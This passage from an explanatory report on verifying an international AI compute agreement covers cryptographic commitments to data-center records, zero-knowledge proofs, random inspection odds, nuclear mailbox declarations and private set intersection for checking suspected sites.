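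Each row also contains the root of the previous row, so the owner cannot alter an old row without breaking the chain. The other country sees only a stream of roots and cannot tell which ones belong to the same warhead, or how many warheads there are, until the owner opens some of these links.

With each root, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden record obeys a rule and reveals nothing else about it. Perry and Zhukov based their rules on discussions with recently retired staff of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The rules require, for example, that times run forward, that journeys take a plausible number of hours, and that warheads are dismantled only at designated places. For these proofs, Perry and Zhukov translated the rules into about 23 million simple equations. A row that obeys the rules provides numbers that solve all the equations, and the proof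 shows that the owner has a solution.

They also built a working prototype and measured its costs on rented cloud computers.

| Task or item | Average |
|---|---|
| Making a commitment | 0.16 seconds |
| Preparing the data for a proof | about 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Generating the proof | about 33 minutes |
| Checking the proof | under 0.025 seconds |
| Size of the commitment | 79 bytes |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |

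Checking the proofs is quick, and Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up only about 22 gigabytes. Generating the proofs is much slower. Each one takes 37 minutes, so 10,000 updates a day would keep about 260 of their machines busy.

Conventional hash functions account for much of this work. According to Perry and Zhukov, proving that a leaf belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 equations with SHA-256 but only 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Poseidon is newer, though, and governments that already distrust each other's standards might be slow to accept it.

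The proofs also depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The parties would therefore have to generate the parameters jointly, using a procedure that is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share of the secret.

Sometimes an owner breaks a rule for an innocent reason. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train carrying a warhead beyond the time the rules allow. Russia cannot prove that it followed the rules, so it marks the row as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. A cheating state could also claim exceptions, so states would have to watch how often others claim them.

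### What would change for chips

State A could afford to give each chip a passport. If it had two million chips and each needed one update a year, it could generate the proofs with about 140 of Perry and Zhukov's machines, a small expense for a country with 30 AI data centers.

Keeping one record per site, with rules for chips entering and leaving it, would probably be simpler. A site's new chip count must equal the old count plus arrivals, minus departures and certified destructions. Every shipment that leaves one site must arrive at another. State A could also prove that it gave 14 days' notice of a shipment, as the MIRI draft requires, without revealing the route. It would commit to the planned shipment when it gave notice, then prove that the chips left at least 14 days later and went to the destination in the hidden record.

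The timing of updates could reveal more about data centers than about warheads. In Perry and Zhukov's system, a country sends a commitment as soon as something happens. They acknowledge that an observer could match commitments with satellite images. If State A sent a burst of updates while trucks were arriving at a new campus, a rival could guess which site they described. State A could instead send the same number of updates every week, adding filler updates when needed.

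Perry and Zhukov assume that the underlying databases are accurate. They argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep honest internal records, because a misplaced warhead could be stolen or used without authorization. Keeping a second, false database could also confuse either country's own staff. A missing chip is expensive but not dangerous in the same way, and State A's records come from many operators. Chip counts are therefore more likely to contain errors, and inspectors would find it harder to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

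### A fixed record can still be false

A commitment proves that State A has not changed a record, but not that the record was true in the first place. If State A leaves out a thirty-first site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the record for that map square will falsely show no site. The Merkle tree, the proof of the total and the proofs about updates would all still work. State A could even publish 256 random bits as its root, and nobody would notice until State A failed to open a record.

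A commitment makes it harder to adjust a lie later, because State A has to decide what to leave out on the first day, before it knows what a rival's satellites have detected. If inspectors later find the thirty-first site, State A can't claim that it was on the list all along. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught this way gives a state a reason to declare everything at the start. That reason is weaker for a site that State A expects nobody to find.

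All the other parties must receive the same root, or State A could commit to one list for its allies and another for its rivals. Even with a shared root, outsiders can't cross-check anything until State A reveals some of the data behind it, so State A would also have to publish a figure, such as a total that others can test against chip sales.

### Lost keys and stolen records

State A has to keep the random numbers for every record, possibly for decades. Perry and Zhukov simplify this by having each country calculate all its random numbers from one long-term secret key. If State A lost that key and had no other copy of the numbers, it could not open any of its records, and other governments could not tell whether the loss was an accident or an excuse for hiding a false record. An agreement could treat a record that State A cannot open as a discrepancy and require an inspection of the site.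 State A could also divide a backup of the key among several officials, as an inspectorate could do with the key to its register.

A thief who obtained the key could start guessing entries again. If State A had published only a root, the thief would have to guess all thirty entries at once, which would be impractical unless the thief already knew most of them. Opening an entry makes guessing easier, because State A also hands over the codes of neighboring branches. One of these codes covers a single map square, and a thief with the key could find out in about a minute whether a simple site entry was behind it.

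A hacker could still steal the ministry's readable register, which commitments do not protect. The inspectorate holds only codes and the entries State A has opened, so it is a less valuable target than it would be with a full register. If State A keeps the cooling plans at the sites, the ministry needs only their hashes to build the commitment.

### Future code-breaking

A data center's coordinates may stay useful to an attacker for 20 years, so State A has to consider what a rival could do with its published codes in the future. Encrypted lists like those in Garwin's 1990 proposal are risky because a rival can store them until someone breaks the encryption. Hashes can be safer. If State A adds a 512-bit random number to each record before hashing it and publishes only the resulting 256-bit code, every possible entry should match that code when combined with any of a huge number of random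 numbers. Even a rival with unlimited computing power could not tell which entry was real, provided that the hash function mixes its inputs as intended. This has the same effect as deleting characters in Garwin's scheme, since the published code is too short to contain the secret.

Binding is more likely to fail. Garwin in 2001 and the National Research Council in 2005 both used SHA-1, then a US government standard, as their example of a secure hash function. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 code. A state that had secretly learned how to do this earlier could have prepared two versions of a site entry with the same code, one listing 20,000 H100-equivalents and the other 100,000, and decided later which to show. This technique does not by itself let a state change an honest commitment it has already made. To do that, the state would have to find a new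 record that matches the published code, which is much harder than finding any two records that match each other.

A large enough quantum computer would create a similar problem for Pedersen's commitments. State A could use it to find the relation between *g* and *h*, then claim that an old commitment contained a different capacity. The capacities would remain hidden, because every possible capacity fits the commitment with some random number. Anyone with such a computer could also forge the proofs in Perry and Zhukov's prototype.

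Philippe and colleagues recommend making new commitments with a different combination of hash functions if doubts arise about the old functions. State A would have to do this while the old functions were still secure, and could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the new codes covered the same records. Cryptographers expected SHA-1 to fail many years before anyone demonstrated that it could, so State A may have time to switch. But it would get no such warning if an intelligence agency found the weakness first and kept it secret.

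## Opening committed entries during inspections

A commitment prevents State A from changing its thirty entries, but the entries could still be false, so inspectors have to compare them with the buildings. Each comparison reveals a building's location. What the inspectors learn in return depends largely on who chooses which entry to open.

### One inspection from start to finish

The inspectors need a list to pick from, and the map tree is a poor one. Only 30 of its 236,000 squares contain a site, so someone picking squares at random would hit one about once in 7,900 tries. State A can instead number its entries from 1 to 30 and publish a separate commitment for each, as it would to prove its national total. An inspection then takes six steps:

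1. The inspectorate and State A each choose a secret number from 0 to 29, publish a commitment to it, and then reveal it. They add the numbers, divide by 30 and add 1 to the remainder. If the numbers are 11 and 5, they have picked entry 17. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.
2. The notice period starts. State A has perhaps 12 hours to receive the inspectors at the site.
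3. State A opens the outer layer of entry 17, which gives an address in region 5. The inspectors check it against the published root.
4. The inspectors travel to the site.
5. State A opens the middle layer, which declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and contains the code for the list of serial numbers. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random and look for those chips.
6. The inspectors compare what they found with the record and report a match or a discrepancy.

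Inspectors who check only for listed chips can discover that some are missing, but not that there are undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the building's power draw with what its declared chips should use, which could reveal undeclared chips in the same halls.

The numbering would reveal how many sites State A has unless State A added filler entries, as it could for the proof of its total. With 30 fillers, inspectors would need to draw about twelve entries to reach six real sites, but they would lose only the time it takes to open each filler.

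The notice period is the weak point, because State A learns which site to prepare as soon as the entry is drawn, before inspectors can get there. If 5,000 of the site's chips were at a hidden location, eight trucks could bring them back overnight. Technicians would struggle to reconnect them by morning, so inspectors should check that the chips are running as well as present. The inspectorate could also give State A sealed cameras for the loading docks at all its sites. State A would install them itself, and inspectors would watch the past week's recording when they arrived.

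### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose 3 of the 30 entries are false because each lists 20,000 chips that are somewhere else. If State A decides the order in which entries are opened, it will leave these three until last, and inspectors could open 27 entries without finding a problem. An honest State A would produce the same 27 clean results, so those results are no evidence about the other three.

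In their North Korean case, Philippe and colleagues expect that American confidence would grow faster if inspectors could pick sites at random, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

If inspectors open 6 entries at random, the chance that they miss all three false ones is

(27/30) × (26/29) × (25/28) × (24/27) × (23/26) × (22/25) ≈ 0.50

so they have about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one.

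| Entries opened at random (of 30) | 1 false entry | 3 false entries | 6 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 28% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| 10 | 33% | 72% | 93% |
| 15 | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% | over 99% |

If a rival starts out 30 percent sure that State A has three false entries, six clean inspections of randomly chosen entries should lower that to 18 percent. Six clean inspections of entries that State A chose should leave it at 30 percent.

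The table assumes that inspectors always recognize a false entry when they visit the site. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which applies the same sampling to satellites that might carry nuclear warheads, allows for inspections that miss a warhead. If inspectors recognized a false entry only 80 percent of the time, opening six entries would have a 42 percent chance of exposing at least one of the three false ones.

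Letting State A choose sites is still useful for those a rival already knows. It could voluntarily open its four largest campuses, which would let inspectors check half of its declared chips while revealing little new. Drawing six of the remaining 26 entries at random would then give a 56 percent chance of catching at least one false entry if three were false. This seems better for both sides than drawing at random from all 30.

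### Mailbox declarations at nuclear plants

The IAEA has long used a simpler way to make operators commit to their records before an inspection. The operator of a nuclear fuel plant regularly files records in a "mailbox", such as a sealed computer, without knowing whether inspectors will come to check them. Inspectors arrive on random dates, read the mailbox, and measure a sample of the items it lists.

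*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole plant from such a sample. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare each item before learning which ones inspectors will check, and must not alter an item between its selection and its measurement.

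The method was tested at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes reactor fuel. Over six months in 1993, staff recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods. IAEA inspectors came unannounced eight times.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Records filed one day after the event | about 80% |
| Records filed three days after, mostly because of weekends | about 15% |
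| Assemblies on site at an average inspection | about 160 |
| Assemblies packed within 7 days of production | about 40% |
| Time for inspectors to identify the assemblies to check | about 3 hours |

The inspectors found discrepancies between the mailbox, the plant's own lists and the items on the floor. Fishbone and colleagues attribute them to software limits, data errors, items that inspectors could not reach, and the plant continuing to work during the inspections. They conclude that the mailbox and the surprise visits are practical. But nobody tried to cheat as part of the test, so it did not measure how often inspectors would detect cheating.

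Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated a rate for plants that enrich uranium. In their example, an operator secretly uses a fifth of a plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of undeclared material. It avoids the two weeks of the scheduled annual inspection, which leaves 351 days. With *r* random inspections, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is

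1 − (1 − 19/351)<sup>*r*</sup>

which reaches 50 percent at 13 inspections a year. They propose video cameras to catch an operator who removes evidence after learning that inspectors are coming. Under an approach agreed in 1983, operators have to admit inspectors to the halls where the centrifuges run within two hours.

State A's chips satisfy the first condition more easily than fuel assemblies do, because the chips stay in the same building for years. A commitment satisfies the second without giving the inspectorate a readable file. The third is harder to satisfy for State A than for Westinghouse. The IAEA knew the plant's address and could arrive unannounced, whereas State A learns of a first visit before the inspectors know where to go. After that visit, inspectors can return unannounced.

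Surprise visits could also catch a prohibited training run. By Boyer and colleagues' formula, three random visits a year to a site would have a 57 percent chance of coinciding with a 90-day run. Visiting all thirty sites that often would take 90 visits a year, and State A would have to open every entry first. No realistic number of visits would catch a run that passed the MIRI draft's limit within three hours.

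### Asking whether a suspected site is in the record

Opening entries cannot reveal a site that State A left out. Philippe and colleagues propose a separate test for this, using the rule that every map square has exactly one leaf. A rival that suspects an undeclared site sends State A the square's coordinates. State A opens the leaf for that square and proves whether it declared a site there. If it did, the two sides inspect the site later, and if it did not, inspectors make a special visit to find out what is in the building.

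State A could limit its answer by adding another layer to each leaf, so that the first opening reveals only "site" or "no site". The rival would still learn a lot. A "site" confirms that the building is an AI data center. The rival thought the seventh building in region 1 had a 50 percent chance of being a declared AI site and a 10 percent chance of being an undeclared one. A "no site" for that building would double the chance of an undeclared site to 20 percent and give inspectors a good reason to go there.

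The question gives State A clues about the rival's intelligence, as a submission to the inspectorate could. State A also learns from what the rival doesn't ask. If the rival asks about eight places in five years and never about State A's hidden cluster, State A can be more confident that the cluster is safe. Philippe and colleagues do not discuss either leak. A question about a hidden site also gives State A a chance to start emptying it, so the inspectors should be ready to leave for the site when the rival asks.

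The rival could disguise its real suspicions by also asking about other squares. A hundred squares picked at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of including a declared site, so State A's answers would reveal very little. But most would be fields and forests, which State A would dismiss as decoys. A convincing decoy needs a large building with a large power supply, and such a building may well be one of State A's declared sites.

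An agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions. If satellites show 300 buildings in State A that could be AI data centers, a rival with unlimited questions could ask about all 300 and learn nearly the whole list. With ten questions a year, that would take 30 years, although a rival that started with the most likely buildings would find most of the sites much sooner. Perry and Zhukov include a similar limit in their system for warheads, which lets each country challenge the other's records only at agreed intervals. They leave the length of those intervals to negotiators.

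Requiring evidence is another way to prevent fishing. If the rival has to show the inspectorate that a building is at least 80 percent likely to be an AI data center, a "yes" from State A can raise the rival's confidence by at most 20 percentage points, rather than from, say, 5 percent to 100. But a well-disguised site leaves weak evidence, so a strict rule would block questions about the places State A had hidden best. A reasonable compromise might be to allow the rival five questions a year without evidence, and more if it has evidence to support them.

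### Comparing two secret lists

Private set intersection could hide from State A which squares the rival asks about. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* describes it as a way for two or more parties to find the entries their private lists have in common without revealing the rest. The rival would list the squares it suspects, State A would list the squares it declared, and the rival would learn which squares are on both lists.

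In one common method, each side raises numbers to a secret power. Suppose State A declares squares 2 and 3, and its rival suspects squares 3 and 5. State A's secret power is 3 and the rival's is 5. After every calculation, they divide by 23 and keep the remainder.

| Square | On whose list | After the owner's power | After the other side's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | State A | 2<sup>3</sup> → 8 | 8<sup>5</sup> → 16 |
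| 3 | State A | 3<sup>3</sup> → 4 | 4<sup>5</sup> → 12 |
| 3 | Rival | 3<sup>5</sup> → 13 | 13<sup>3</sup> → 12 |
| 5 | Rival | 5<sup>5</sup> → 20 | 20<sup>3</sup> → 19 |

Both sides' versions of square 3 end up as 12, because the order of the two powers makes no difference. State A sends its list in the third-column form, in random order, and the rival applies its own power to it. The rival also sends its own masked list, and State A applies its power and returns the results in order. The rival can then see that square 3 matches and square 5 does not. State A sees only how many squares the rival submitted. (With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret power by trial and error, so real systems use far larger ones.)

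If the rival submits 31 suspected sites and finds 30 matches, it can ask to inspect the remaining one. The comparison does not reveal to State A that the rival had found the other 30. But the rival now knows for certain that all 30 are declared AI sites, so the comparison protects the rival's intelligence much better than it protects State A.

It also makes fishing harder to notice. State A cannot tell whether the rival submitted 31 well-founded suspicions or 31 guesses, so the inspectorate would have to read the rival's list to enforce an evidence requirement. If the list had no length limit, the rival could submit every square on the map.

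State A could also cheat by submitting all 236,000 squares as its list. Every square the other side suspected would then match, and no site would look undeclared. State A would therefore have to prove that its list contained only the sites it committed to in its published root. The two sides also need a rule for data centers that straddle two squares, since otherwise a declared site could look undeclared.

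*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for arms control, but for software flaws instead of sites. It is meant for governments that stockpile secret ways to break into computers, and it tells two governments when they hold the same one without revealing anything else. Each then has less reason to keep the flaw secret and more reason to let the software's maker fix it.

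Reinhold and colleagues' first version stored hashes of the entries in a shared database, which left it open to the same guessing attack as a site entry hashed without a random number. A government could run the attack on its own computers without anyone noticing. A list of hashed map squares would be even easier to guess. They also warn that a government could submit invented entries to test what others hold, just as a rival could submit guesses about buildings.

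Their second version uses multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. Each government adds random dummy entries to hide how many real ones it has. A government learns that someone else holds one of its entries, but not who. This anonymity would not help State A, because in a comparison between two parties the other holder is obvious. *Arms Control in Cyberspace*, a page from TU Darmstadt, where the system originated, acknowledges that the system does not yet meet all its conceptual requirements.

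No published scheme seems to apply private set intersection to declared sites, for nuclear weapons or for AI. The cryptography is probably easier than negotiating how long the lists may be and how often the parties may compare them. Those limits determine how much State A reveals.

### What remains known afterwards

State A cannot take back an address after opening the entry that contains it. If inspectors open six new entries a year, they will know half the sites after two and a half years and all of them after five. How much this helps a rival depends on who the inspectors are. In Philippe and colleagues' plan, the United States inspects North Korea directly, so every opening gives the rival another address. If an inspectorate opens the entries instead, the rival learns an address only through a leak or by watching the inspectors.

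Inspectors might not be difficult to follow. If they fly to a city in region 5, drive for two hours and spend three days at one building, a rival with satellites or an informant at the airport can find the building. State A could transport the inspectors in closed vehicles and have them stop at four other industrial plants on each trip, which would leave the rival with five candidates. State A would have to use the same four plants every time, because if they changed, the rival could pick out the data center as the only site visited on every trip.

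Opening some entries can also expose others by elimination. Suppose the rival knows that an important training run is taking place in region 5, where all six sites look alike. If it learns that inspectors have opened three of the six entries and found that none of those sites hosts the run, it has three candidates left. Its uncertainty has fallen by one bit, even though the entry for the site hosting the run is unopened. Similarly, subtracting the capacities in 29 opened entries from the national total would give the exact capacity of the last site.

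Perry and Zhukov describe similar deductions for warheads. If a country reveals that it repaired a warhead at a particular site, the previous record for that warhead must give the same location, because a repair does not move it. Negotiators should therefore consider what an opened entry implies about other records, as well as what it contains.

The order of openings matters most if the agreement collapses halfway. After 15 random openings, other governments would have had an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of three false entries. They would also know, on average, two of the four largest campuses, three of the six sites in region 5 and ten of the small sites. If State A had chosen the order, it could have opened the four campuses and eleven small sites first. That would have protected its secrets better, but with no sites in region 5 opened, the other governments would have learned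 almost nothing about that region.

A rival could join the agreement to collect addresses and then leave. State A can reduce this risk by insisting that both sides open sites at the same rate, so that each reveals as many addresses as it receives. Even then, the side with better satellites reveals more than it learns, since it probably already knew most of the other's sites.

Baker notes that under START, New START and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. All three treaties have ended, but both governments still know the locations. If the agreement on compute collapsed, a commitment would at least keep the unopened half of State A's entries secret, which a full register could not do.

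Inspectors' knowledge of the equipment inside a site goes out of date much faster. In 2021 the IAEA lost the access to Iran's centrifuge production that the 2015 nuclear deal had given it. The IAEA (2025) reported that after more than four years it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and held, and that it could not restore this knowledge. If an AI agreement lapsed for four years, State A's rivals would still have the addresses, but the chip counts would be useless.

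### Updating the record when chips move

Philippe and colleagues avoid most updates by assuming a freeze, monitored by satellite, in which North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites. State A's operators cannot go years without replacing chips, but they can pause for a day, so State A should halt all chip shipments between the draw and the end of the count.

The record must be recent for a comparison to be meaningful. Suppose technicians at a 100,000-chip site replace the 5 percent of chips that fail each year, or about 14 a day. If State A updates its record every quarter, up to 1,250 of the listed chips may be gone by the time inspectors arrive. An inspector looking for 60 random serial numbers would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing, even though State A had done nothing wrong. With weekly updates, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The Westinghouse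 staff kept daily records for a plant with far fewer items.

Each update produces a new root, and inspectors should use the last one published before the draw. Otherwise State A could rewrite the entry once it knew which site they had picked.

State A might also list the same 20,000 serial numbers at two sites and truck the chips to whichever site was drawn. Six random openings would include both sites only 3.4 percent of the time (6/30 × 5/29), so comparing opened lists would rarely expose the duplication. A zero-knowledge proof that no serial number appears twice in the whole record would rule this out without opening any entries. State A could respond by inventing serial numbers for one of the sites, but inspectors could catch that by opening that site alone, which six draws would include 20 percent of the time.

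Inspectors can still use old roots after a state updates its record. Suppose State A learns that a rival has found its hidden site, so it adds the site to its next record as a new building. Inspectors can ask State A to open the entry for the same map square in last year's record. If that entry shows no site but old satellite images show a data center already running there, the entry and the images together prove State A's violation.

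Updates after an attack are more sensitive. After the June 2025 strikes damaged Iran's nuclear sites, the agency asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information on the affected facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran did not provide what inspectors needed, and the IAEA (2026) told it in January that without declarations and access the agency could not conclude that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran had reason to worry that describing the damage would show its attackers what had survived. State A could reduce this risk by committing to the updated entry within days of an attack and opening it months later, when repairs had made the damage report less useful to an attacker. Inspectors would have to wait, but they would know that State A had committed to its account before it could learn what others had found out.

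### Checks that require access to the building

Current proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on what chips are doing inside known data centers. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into the chips, taps that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Someone also has to install them, and inspectors have to check them for tampering. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task, and none of these devices can do it without access to the building.

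The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to switch chips off if the inspectorate can't be confident about what they are doing. Inspectors or approved devices must then verify continuously that the chips stay off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

An agreement that requires devices in every data center from the first day makes it hard to open entries gradually, because State A would have to give the inspectorate all thirty addresses at once. Commitments could still help keep those addresses from rival governments, and sensors could send their reports through a central office so that the network connection did not reveal the sensors' locations. But the odds in the table would no longer matter, because inspectors would visit every site.

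Gradual opening fits a cap on chip holdings better, since a sample of sites can provide good evidence that the counts are accurate. It could also cover the years before monitoring devices are ready. State A could commit to daily logs of what its chips were doing, much as the Westinghouse plant filed daily records. Inspectors could then open a random selection when they visited. The hardware would have to produce logs that State A could not falsify, and Baker and colleagues say researchers have yet to solve that problem.
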